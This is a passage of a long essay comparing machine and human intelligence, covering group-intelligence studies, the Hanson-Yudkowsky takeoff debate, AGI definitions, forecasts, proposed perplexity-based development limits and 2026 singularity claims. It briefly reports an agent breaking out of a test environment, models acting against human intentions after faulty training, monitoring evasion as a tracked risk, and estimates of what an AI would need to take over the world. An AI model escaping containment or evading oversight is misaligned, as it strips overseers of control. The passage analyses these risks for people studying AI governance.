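The game is weak evidence about the limits of groups. Kasparov read the World Team's discussion forum during the game, and the team could not read his thoughts. Yudkowsky added a footnote saying that this weakened the evidence substantially, but he used the game again in his 2017 reply to Chollet without mentioning the problem. A majority vote is also a poor way to find the best move when most voters can't judge it, as Condorcet's theorem would suggest. And Kasparov had learned from generations of recorded games, so he was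 not an example of a mind working without a civilisation's knowledge.

Psychologists have tested smaller groups under better conditions. Patrick Laughlin and colleagues reported in 2006 that groups of three to five people solved a type of code-breaking puzzle better than the best of the same number of people working alone. Pairs did only as well as the better of two people working alone.

In a study published in *Science* in 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues gave a wide variety of tasks to 699 people working in groups of two to five. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others, which suggested that groups have a general intelligence, as individuals seem to. This group intelligence was only weakly related to the members' average intelligence or to the most intelligent member's. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions and took more equal turns speaking.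 If this holds generally, adding a brilliant member to a group may not help it much.

Later studies produced conflicting evidence about this result. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested 312 people in 2017 and found that individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others combined 22 studies with more than 5,000 participants. They again found a general group intelligence and concluded that how members worked together predicted it better than individual skill did.

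Neither result can settle whether one machine could outdo humanity, because the groups were tiny and none had a member far beyond the human range. But the studies suggest that organisation can matter as much as talent, and this will be just as true of a group of machines.

### Hanson's case for growth spread across an economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether one mind could surpass the rest of the world, first on their shared blog in 2008 and again before an audience in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects these exchanges. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve itself within weeks or even hours until it was far more capable than anything else in the world. According to the book's summary of the debate, Yudkowsky put the probability of such a sudden rise at more than 10 per cent, and Hanson put it at less than 1 per cent.

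Hanson measured ability by the total capacity to do things, which is roughly what economists measure as output. The world has about ten billion people, to the nearest power of ten. By that measure, a machine would need about ten billion times one person's capacity, or 33 doublings, to be able to take over the world. Yudkowsky thought the requirement was lower. He expected an AI that had reached a critical point to need only another hundredfold to millionfold improvement to invent molecular nanotechnology, which would give it its own factories.

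Hanson's favourite historical case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, decades before most people used them. Despite this head start on a self-improving technology, the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

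Hanson compared minds to cities. By one estimate, the land in and around New York was worth $28 trillion in 2006, mainly because of how people had organised themselves there. No one has a deep theory of why New York works, and no one expects a genius to find one and design a city that outcompetes all others. Hanson expected improvements to minds to come gradually too, from many sources, and to leak from one developer to another. He thought the gains from the three great accelerations of the past, the arrival of humans, then farming, then industry, had spread more evenly each time.

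Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools left the team's brains unchanged, whereas an AI could rewrite the program it thinks with. He pointed again to the chimpanzee, whose brain is about a third the size of ours. Hanson replied that humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees through culture, which let each generation keep what the last had learned. The collective-brain researchers would agree with Hanson, and reaching the Moon did take many people working together.

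The debaters also disagreed about how much a small lead would help a firm. Carl Shulman, who had written guest posts for the debate, argued that a firm whose simulated workers ran 10 per cent faster than anyone else's would soon control the whole market. Hanson thought a firm had to be better at many things at once. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson was right about real markets. He had just recalled a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others, yet the weak ones still took ten years to close.

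AI has since developed more as Hanson expected than as Yudkowsky did. In 2011 Hanson expected machine abilities to come mainly from vast amounts of knowledge and computing power, while in 2013 Yudkowsky still expected AI to be "mostly about algorithms". Today's leading systems learned from vast amounts of text using huge numbers of chips, and several competing companies have built them. But Hanson also expected scanned human brains to arrive first. And because people built today's systems, their development cannot show what will happen once AI builds AI.

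Hanson never denied that machines would surpass humanity. According to Yudkowsky, he predicted that once machines could do human work, the world economy would double in somewhere between a month and a year. An economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. He and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about whether one machine or a whole economy of machines would surpass humanity as a whole.

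### A thousand times the researchers

Copying could take machines from the first threshold to the second without any machine that outdoes humanity by itself. Solomonoff had assumed that ten thousand human-level machines would equal the computer science community. How much further copies would speed up research depends on how discovery responds to extra researchers. The economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for this in 1995, which Ord writes as

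dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is each researcher's productivity. As in the discussion of Solomonoff's model, the exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and the exponent β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find.

One machine as productive as a person would add almost nothing to a field of 10,000 researchers, just as one machine added almost nothing to the institute with 1,000 staff. Chollet's argument is correct about such a machine, and would still be correct if the machine were several times better than any researcher in the field.

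Suppose someone runs enough copies to multiply the number of researchers by 1,000. The pace rises by a factor of 1,000^λ. The table applies this to a field in which human researchers would need 20 years to double the level of technology, then 40, 80 and 160 years for the next three doublings. The equation gives this pattern when β is 1.

| λ | Pace of research | Time for the first doubling | Time for all four doublings |
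|---|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 1 | 20 years | 300 years |
| 0.5 | 32 times | 7.6 months | 9.5 years |
| 0.8 | 250 times | 29 days | 14 months |
| 1 | 1,000 times | 7 days | 3.6 months |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, but this slows people and machines in the same proportion, so the speed-up stays the same throughout. Duplication matters far more, since with λ at 0.5, going 1,000 times as fast would take a million times as many researchers. A 32-fold speed-up is still very large, and it doesn't require machines more able than a human researcher.

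Ord makes a similar point about models in which better algorithms let the same chips run more copies, which then find better algorithms. He calls the result a "labour explosion", because the copies become more numerous but not more intelligent. He regards it as a lower limit, since the machines could also make themselves smarter.

The equation leaves out experiments. Ten million copies running on one H100 each would occupy about a quarter of the world's AI chips, and AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers who were a thousand times faster would make progress only 50 times as fast, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.57, though he was considering the speed of researchers rather than their number.

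Speed of thought may matter more than the number of thinkers. Yudkowsky observed that science seems to gain much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists, because discoveries depend on earlier ones no matter how many people are working. He admitted that this was an impression based on limited knowledge of other fields. A machine that thinks faster reaches each discovery sooner, until it has to wait for an experiment.

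### Identical colleagues

Nobody knows what λ would be for copies of a machine. Economists' estimates come from human researchers, and copies would work together differently.

Several differences should raise it. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), notes that AI agents can exchange information very quickly, that copies of one model are less likely to have conflicting aims, and that a single coordinator could in principle deal with every agent directly. In a human organisation where each manager supervises ten people, ten million workers need about seven levels of management, and messages can go wrong at every level.

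Developers can also copy a trained program exactly, along with its skills. In the computer simulations of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, the buildup of culture over generations depended mainly on how accurately learners copied. Social learning and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions only if accuracy was above about 85 per cent, or nearly 100 per cent if few individuals had learned from others at the start. A discovery that one copy makes during its work is harder to share, because the copy has to write notes for the others or developers have to retrain the model.

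Copies do worse on variety, the third influence on a collective brain. In Condorcet's theorem, the majority of 101 voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time is right 98 per cent of the time, but only because they vote independently. Copies that always give the same answer are still right only 60 per cent of the time. If they answer half of the questions independently and the rest identically, their majority is right about 79 per cent of the time, and adding copies cannot raise this above 80 per cent.

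Using different models may not solve the problem. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of test questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies made them.

How much the similarity between copies of an AI matters depends on the work. In mathematics, a computer can check a finished proof, so a shared mistake does little harm. The copies may still all overlook the same promising approach, though developers can assign them different ones. In a field without quick checks, such as economic policy, ten million copies could all confidently reach the same false conclusion.

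### One machine or many

Good thought it might be a matter of definition whether closely connected machines were one machine or several. Some recent writers expect advanced AI to be a collective from the beginning.

Tomašev and colleagues describe a "patchwork AGI", a network of specialised agents that can together do everything a person can, although none can alone. In their example, one agent plans a financial report, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses the trends. They expect AI to develop this way because businesses won't pay for the most powerful model when a cheaper specialist is good enough.

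Tomašev and colleagues had another reason, which has weakened. When they wrote, most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. A year later, the best models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a single general system looks more likely than it did.

A patchwork could arrive unnoticed, because each agent would still fail a test of general ability. The paper suggests watching for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across many fields. This test also needs a comparison with humans, because the four agents in the example pass it for financial reports, which a single human analyst can write.

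Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call the idea of a single, enormous self-improving mind "almost certainly wrong". They argue that human intelligence is already collective, so it is unclear what "human scale" means. Language, writing and bureaucracy each combined people into a system more capable than any one person. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, but the system still worked. They expect the next such leap to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents.

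Part of their evidence comes from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Two of these, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, often produced something like a debate between different points of view, and encouraging the debate made them more accurate. This is good evidence that argument improves reasoning, but because each debate took place inside a single model, it is as consistent with one powerful mind as with a society of them.

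The two thresholds specify whether the comparison is with one person or with many, but these papers show that it also requires deciding how many machines to count.

| | Compared with one person | Compared with a large organisation or humanity |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | Good's ultraintelligent machine | A single AI that improves itself until it outdoes everyone |
| Many machines | A patchwork AGI | Solomonoff's artificial research community, or an economy of machines |

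Machines need not reach these thresholds in a fixed order. A million agents, each no better than an average programmer, might produce more software than any company before one machine matched the best programmer. Machines would then cross the collective threshold first in that field, and tests of individual models would not detect it. If people work alongside the agents, as Evans and colleagues expect, it may also be impossible to tell how much the machines contributed.

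The number of machines matters less to the question of who controls them. Yudkowsky told Chollet that it makes little practical difference whether an AI consists of a hundred agents or one, if it pursues its goals coherently. Ten million copies working for one company could divide up tasks as a collective and still act as a single power. Evans and colleagues want AI agents with different roles and values to check one another, as courts and auditors do, but copies that make the same errors and answer to the same owner would do this poorly.

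## Thresholds in definitions, forecasts and proposed limits, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, AI companies, researchers and campaigners began to include comparisons between machines and people in definitions, public forecasts and proposed rules. Many of these comparisons did not make clear whether "humans" meant each person separately or everyone together.

### Whom the machine has to beat

*Levels of AGI*, published by Morris and colleagues in November 2023, set out Google DeepMind's scale of AGI levels as a grid. The rows rank performance from "emerging", roughly the level of an unskilled person, to "superhuman". The columns separate narrow systems, which do one kind of task, from general ones. Only mental tasks count, and a general system must reach a level on most of them to be rated at that level. The paper placed ChatGPT at the lowest general level and AlphaFold at the highest narrow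 one. A later version renamed the 99th-percentile level from "virtuoso" to "exceptional". A general system that reached the top level, which requires outperforming every human, would count as artificial superintelligence.

That standard compares the machine with one person at a time. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, reserved the word "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms tens of thousands of coordinated experts. A machine could therefore be a superintelligence on the company's 2023 scale and fall far short of the 2026 definition.

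Hendrycks and colleagues compare machines with a single well-educated adult. Their AGI score covers ten mental abilities, taken from a standard psychological theory of intelligence and weighted at 10 per cent each. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. A machine with a full score would match one well-educated adult, who might still be much worse than specialists at their own work.

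Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, which he called "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". This description combines the individual and collective yardsticks, because each copy surpasses nearly any individual and the copies together form a very large organisation. A million copies running nonstop at ten times human speed would do as many hours of thinking each week as about 42 million people working 40-hour weeks.

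Amodei believed that experiments, scarce data and human institutions would slow the geniuses down, so he did not expect an instant transformation. He guessed that the geniuses would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". If "all humans" means each human, the ban would cover a single copy of a model somewhat better than Amodei's. If it means all humans together, the ban would not cover that copy, though it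 might cover a large number of copies.

| Text | What the machine has to surpass | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, top level | Every human, on most mental tasks | Individual |
| Genewein and colleagues, superintelligence | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Collective |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, AGI | One well-educated adult (matching is enough) | Individual |
| Amodei, powerful AI | A Nobel Prize winner, in millions of fast copies | Both |
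| October 2025 statement | "All humans" | Unclear |

### Musk's two dates

Most forecasters give one date. Amodei, for example, believes that AI will beat humans "in almost everything" by 2027, according to Fortune. Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, has repeatedly given two dates, one for when AI will surpass a single person and another for when it will surpass all of humanity.

| When he spoke | Smarter than any single human | Smarter than all humans combined |
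|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Around the end of 2025 | Within five years, so by about 2029 |
| December 2024 | By the end of 2025 | Perhaps 2027 or 2028, almost certainly by 2030 |
| June 2025 | 2025, or 2026 "for sure" | No date |
| January 2026 | By the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 2030 or 2031 |

Over the 21 months between the first and last rows, both predicted dates moved one or two years later. The individual threshold was never more than two years away, and the collective one was about five years away in both the first and last rows. Fortune also reports a prediction, made just after SpaceX's stock-market listing in 2026, that money will stop being relevant "at some point in the future".

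Musk has not explained how anyone would recognise either threshold, or why about four years should separate them. This is a bigger weakness than a missed date. A forecast that slips by a year or two is not necessarily bad, since the event may still happen soon afterwards.

Musk's four-year gap is possible under some rough assumptions. Suppose the first machine better than any person could run as ten million copies. Matching eight billion people by numbers alone would take 800 times as many. If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year, as it did recently, reaching that number would take about seven years. If better software also tripled the number of copies each chip could run every year, it would take under three and a half. This calculation treats humanity's ability as the total of its members' abilities, but the ability of a group of people or machines is not a simple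 sum.

### No single scale

Kevin Kelly, the critic of Kurzweil's milestone chart, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He thought each mind was a mixture of many abilities, strong in some and weak in others. People instead imagine intelligence as a ladder, with insects near the bottom, humans higher up and superhuman machines above them. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, and a pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, but nobody would place either above humans on that ladder.

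A machine that was better than every person at every mental task would rank above people however the tasks were weighted. That comparison requires no scale, so Kelly's objection does not apply to Good's definition. It does apply to existing machines, which are better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is why a single IQ score has any predictive value. Scores on different AI tests also tend to rise together, and Epoch AI combines many of them into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index is better at ranking models than at measuring the gaps between them, because ten points at the bottom may not represent the same gain in ability as ten points at the top. A pattern found among people, or among language models, also may not hold in comparisons between a model and a person.

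Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter showed in 2007 that one can define a single scale mathematically. They imagined testing an agent in every environment that a computer could simulate:

intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × V

Here V is the reward the agent can expect to earn in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit of length halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. The scale covers squirrels, people and machines, but no computer can calculate it exactly. The weights also depend on which programming language someone chooses for the descriptions, and a different choice could put two minds in a different order.

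The problem is worse for the collective threshold, because humanity as a whole has no test score. Researchers can only compare results, for example by estimating how many scientists it would take to match a machine's discoveries in the same time.

### A threshold without an event

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that machines may become very capable but see no special importance in the day they reach AGI. In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), they argue that no level of capability would set off sudden effects. Everyone who knew about the first nuclear explosion understood that something had changed, but a company could build AGI by some reasonable definition and see nothing unusual happen, because businesses and governments would take years or decades to reorganise their work around it.

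The best evidence for their view comes from OpenAI, which was trying to build AGI. People had discussed the popular version of the Turing test as a threshold for decades, but according to OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), it "went whooshing by" and daily life mostly carried on.

Someone who expects an intelligence explosion would answer that one threshold has consequences of its own, because once machines can do AI research better than today's researchers, progress should speed up even if hospitals and banks have not reorganised. But a system could pass that threshold long before or long after it counted as AGI, and even then the speed-up might build over years, as it did in Solomonoff's model.

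People can also attach consequences to a threshold where nothing changes abruptly. The legal alcohol limit decides who loses a licence, even though nothing in a driver's brain changes suddenly at that level. Similarly, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in October 2025 that an independent panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, with effects on payments between the companies. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such a threshold need not mark a change in the world. It is worth setting if it is clear enough to enforce and closely enough related to something that matters.

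### Uneven abilities

In *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI*, Buntz (2026) contrasts two opinions about how close AGI is. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, estimated that he was "basically 70 to 80% there", while a cognitive scientist thought AGI was nowhere close. People looking at the same systems can disagree this much partly because the systems solve some difficult problems but get simple ones wrong, and observers differ in which of these they notice.

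Any single date for human-level AI therefore depends on a rule for combining abilities. Suppose machines match people at mathematics in 2025, at writing in 2027 and at learning on the job in 2035. They reach human level in 2029 if the rule is to average the three dates, but not until 2035 if they must match people at all three abilities. By then they will have had ten years to pull ahead in mathematics.

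Hendrycks and colleagues use an average but warn against relying on it, because a system could score 90 per cent without being able to form lasting memories. Such a system would resemble a brilliant employee with amnesia. They also describe "capability contortions", in which developers use a strength to hide a weakness. For example, if a model keeps no memory of last week's work, developers can give it a long record of that work to reread. This helps until the record grows too long or too expensive to process.

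It is more sensible to forecast abilities separately than to give a single date. A government worried about cyberattacks can ask when machines will outdo the best hackers, without asking whether they can also write a good novel. But then "when will AI surpass humans?", the question most surveys have asked, no longer has one answer.

### The same future, 69 years apart

The survey of machine-learning researchers that found steady opinions about an intelligence explosion also shows how much a question's wording affects the answers. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated when every *occupation* would become fully automatable by the same standard. Both groups were told to consider only whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would adopt them.

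| Survey | All tasks, 50% chance by | All occupations, 50% chance by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The date forecast for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, but in the 2023 survey it was 69 years later. The occupation question followed questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have led people to picture the difficulties and give later dates. Quoting only one of these dates as the opinion of AI researchers leaves out a very different one from the same survey.

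The Forecasting Research Institute used a more specific threshold in April and May 2026. It asked experts and "superforecasters", who have strong records in forecasting contests, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In June, the institute reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* that the median answer, assuming this happens during the century, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

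A professional at the 90th percentile is easier to beat than the best person in the field, but these dates are about twenty years later than Musk's date for surpassing any human. The word "every" explains some of the difference, since the date depends on the last occupation in which machines reach the threshold. The rest is probably disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Both thresholds compare machines with individual workers, so neither is a date for when machines could do more than a whole profession.

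### A limit relative to people

By late 2026 some AI companies wanted to use thresholds to restrain themselves. Amodei had called in September for developers to slow down together, and KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) pointed out that this raised the question of how to measure their speed. One measure already existed in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. But developers keep using computing more efficiently, so the same number of operations produces a stronger model every year.

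On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a different proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarises their two principles. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer must show that its safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

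Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that cautious companies need shared rules so they don't fall behind. They pointed out that in September, after an agent broke out of a test environment, OpenAI had temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. They did not propose a level for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty.

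*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits". This is close to the truth as the proposal stands, because it sets no number for a developer to exceed. But a conditional limit can still be strict, because if companies agreed on a level and the safeguards never arrived, they would have to stop there for good. How strict it would be depends on who decides whether the safeguards are adequate, which the proposal does not specify.

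Limits "relative to people" also leave open whether the comparison is with one person or with all of humanity. If human abilities include what people can do with AI tools, every improvement in those tools raises the limit for the next machine. Genewein and colleagues limited their human experts to 2010 technology to keep the standard from moving in this way.

### How perplexity works

Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". The idea came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, a week earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI's many methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a program to predict or compress a very large body of text.

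Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model reads text and learns to predict each next token, a word or piece of a word. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Perplexity measures the result of the first stage. Researchers give the model text that it has not seen, and record the probability pᵢ that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For n tokens,

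log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln pₙ)

Log-perplexity is also called the loss, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. A model that always narrowed the next token to two equally likely options would have a perplexity of 2 and a loss of about 0.69.

Better prediction also allows better compression, because a program can use short codes for tokens it predicts with high probability. Text takes about 1.43 bits per token to store at a loss of 0.99 and about 1.10 bits at a loss of 0.76, so the compressed file shrinks by nearly a quarter.

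The loss figures in the table come from KIberblick and are for OpenAI's models, which the company tested on its own internal source code. The two middle columns are calculated from the formula, assuming that OpenAI measures loss in natural logarithms per token.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
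| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Not yet reached | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% | Unknown |

A rise from 37 to 47 per cent can reflect such a large change in ability because many tokens are easy to predict, and a model that already predicts those well can improve only on the hard ones. To predict what number a program will print, for example, a model has to work out what the program does.

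Pachocki prefers this measure to ordinary tests, which soon stop being informative because models get nearly everything right. Loss has remained usable for years, and models have gained new abilities as it fell. In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not pass a limit until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One milestone might be a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

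His urgency comes from what happened in mathematics. Soon after OpenAI's researchers switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single internal chat thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and doubts that work on monitoring would keep up.

### What the number leaves out

Pachocki acknowledged several weaknesses. Each company tests on its own text, so one company's 0.76 is not comparable with another's. The number doesn't measure what a model can do, and reasoning step by step makes models much more capable without lowering it. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, either. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the remaining error if the floor were 0.60, but only about a sixth if it were 0.30.

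Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the figures but noted that they leave out a lot. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were released almost three years apart but differ little in loss, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. Loss has fallen steeply since GPT-5.2. Ord suspected that the curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this, although OpenAI had admitted that its sample of unseen text was small. A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens could also have shifted the scores. Yudkowsky observed that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. That is a serious problem for a safety limit, which is meant to stop development before a dangerous ability appears.

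Lower loss does not always mean a more accurate model. Suppose two models each make four choices between two tokens. One gives the right token a probability of 51 per cent every time, so its best guess is always right, and its loss is 0.67. The other gives the right token 95 per cent three times and 30 per cent once. It gets one choice wrong, but its loss is 0.34 because it is confident in the other three.

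Perplexity is an especially odd way to measure how far machines exceed people. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people predicted the next token less well than even a small version of GPT-3. By this measure, machines surpassed individuals years ago, long before they could do most of what an educated adult can. Loss can be used to compare models, but anyone setting a limit on it would still have to find out what human abilities each level corresponds to.

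### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he published Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He wants companies to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but thinks a limit on loss alone would be a poor way to prevent this. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 sets out his three objections in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

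Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, another reasoning model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also points to the gap in ability between GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were roughly equal.

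He also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing how they train a model to make its loss look worse, at almost no cost and without weakening the model.

Finally, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

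In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit, using open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. Among reasoning models with the same underlying loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 52 per cent as fast as among the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held at the leading companies, a year's normal progress would take nearly two years under a limit. Ivanov treats this as the largest slowdown to expect, because companies unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

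If improvement follows the growth equation dA/dt = kAʳ with r above 1, halving its pace by halving k would double the time until a singularity but not prevent it. A limit prevents a runaway only if it stops the feedback, and judging by Ivanov's figures, about half of the improvement would continue under this limit.

Besides loss, Kaplan would track what a model can do after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan's case against relying on loss alone is strong, but Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements", so they disagree less than their argument suggests. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called perplexity a natural measure for many possible schemes to slow development, and hoped other companies would publish theirs.

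The measure of research speed would also capture any increase in the pace of research, however the machines produced it. Loss and test scores describe a single model, and they stay the same whether a company runs one copy of it or ten million. A company could therefore keep every model within an agreed limit and still surpass a whole research community by running more copies, or faster ones. Measuring the increase in pace requires an estimate of how quickly the same company would have progressed without AI, and the company itself holds most of the evidence.

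## Claims in 2026 that the singularity has begun

AI companies hold most of the evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research. In 2026, several leaders of these companies said that the singularity had begun or was about to begin, as did the heads of Stripe, a payments company.

| Date | Speaker | Words |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Elon Musk, xAI | "We are on the event horizon of the singularity" |
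| June 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" |
| January 2026 | Musk | "we have entered the Singularity" |
| 29 April 2026 | Patrick Collison, Stripe | "day 119 of the singularity" |
| 19 May 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "We're at the foothills of the singularity" |
| July 2026 | Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity" |
| 19 October 2026 | Jack Clark, Anthropic | "we're in the early stages of the singularity" |
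| 6 December 2026 | Altman | "on the eve of the singularity" |

Altman said that humanity was past the event horizon, and eighteen months later he said it was on the eve of the singularity. The second claim describes an earlier stage than the first, although AI had become more capable in between, so he can't have been tying the word "singularity" to anything he measured.

### What each of them meant

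In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman called the help AI was giving to AI researchers "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He described a change gradual enough for people to find manageable, and expected that they would still love their families and swim in lakes in the 2030s. He wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit" along "one smooth curve". But an event horizon is a boundary, and a smooth exponential curve has no boundary, for the same reason that it has no knee.

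Altman made his July remark in a podcast interview. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts the remark with Kurzweil's idea of an unmistakable break. Altman's December version is closer to Vinge's. According to *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026), he said on another podcast that the next models, given enough computing power, might invent previously impossible things, from new chips to space elevators. He added that people lack a strong intuition for what much smarter models could do, or how quickly.

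Musk gave the strictest definition. He called the singularity "a point of no return", at which AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence, according to LaPresse (2026). By his own forecasts that month, machines had not yet surpassed either one person or all of humanity.

Hassabis used his phrase to close a Google product launch. A few hours later, he explained that to him the word "singularity" "means the era that we're in" (Albergotti, 2026, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*). He thought that AGI, a machine that matches a person, had not yet arrived but might within four years, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

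Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded Stripe, used "singularity" to mean only fast change. In Stripe's *Opening remarks and product keynote*, Patrick Collison said that counting the days was "a bit tongue in cheek", "but only a bit". He showed a chart of new businesses launching on Stripe each month, which had turned sharply upwards at the start of 2026. In an August letter to investors, Stripe (2026) dated the singularity to 1 January, citing "a large inflection in long-run trends". A boom in new companies would meet that definition even if machines became no more intelligent than they are now.

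Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made his claim to economists and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. He published the lecture two days later in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). His main evidence was that AI had begun to work at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously. He also pointed out that there was only one of him and that he had needed almost 40 years to gain the experience to give the speech. According to 字母榜's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), he compared today's ten million or so human researchers with a possible billion virtual scientists.

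That last comparison is a forecast about the collective threshold. If the virtual scientists were as good as human ones and never duplicated one another's work, a hundred times as many researchers would make progress a hundred times as fast. With a λ of 0.5 in Jones's equation, the speed-up would be tenfold.

### What the speakers stood to gain

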